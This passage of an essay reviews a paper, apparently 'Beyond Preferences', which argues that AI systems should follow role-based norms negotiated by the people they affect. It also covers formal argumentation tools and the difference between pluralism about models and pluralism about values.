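In their place, the paper proposes that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles, and that the people a system affects should negotiate these norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which include admitting when it is unsure what someone wants, leaving hard choices to them, and refusing to help them hurt others.

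According to the paper, current training already works partly this way. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Their ratings, which engineers often call preferences, are therefore evidence about a standard.

People may not agree on the norms. The paper argues that designers can often use norms that people would accept if they negotiated, and that people who disagree can run separate systems when those systems have little effect on others. It also argues that agreeing on a few norms should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences. That seems right, but separate systems don't help when one of them could seriously harm outsiders. For those cases, the paper relies on the hope that people will negotiate at least minimal safety standards.

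The proposal recommends mathematical tools, including formal systems that start with a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, then work out which arguments survive. An argument becomes acceptable again if another argument defeats its attacker. Logics of duty similarly work out which obligations follow from others. According to the paper, the main remaining task is to connect such systems with probability theory, decision theory and machine learning, which is work a formalist could readily take on.

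### Plural models and plural values

Pluralism about models, the view that several frameworks are needed, is independent of pluralism about values, the view that several things are good in themselves and no common scale measures them all. Someone who thinks only happiness matters may still need one model of how training shapes an AI system and another of how a thousand copies of it will interact. A single framework may also satisfy someone who thinks freedom and security have no common measure, if it represents values by sets of utility functions and leaves some choices unranked.

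Using several models and accepting plural values are also supported by different evidence. The slime mould example supports using several models but has no bearing on what is good. The choice between poverty in a democracy and comfort without freedom supports plural values, and a theory without the completeness axiom can represent that choice. Much of the argument in *Beyond Preferences* is of this second kind, so a formalist willing to give up completeness can accept much of it.

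It can be hard to tell which view of values a paper assumes. The readers in the 2026 survey also judged whether each paper treated value as one thing or many, and they agreed only 54% of the time.
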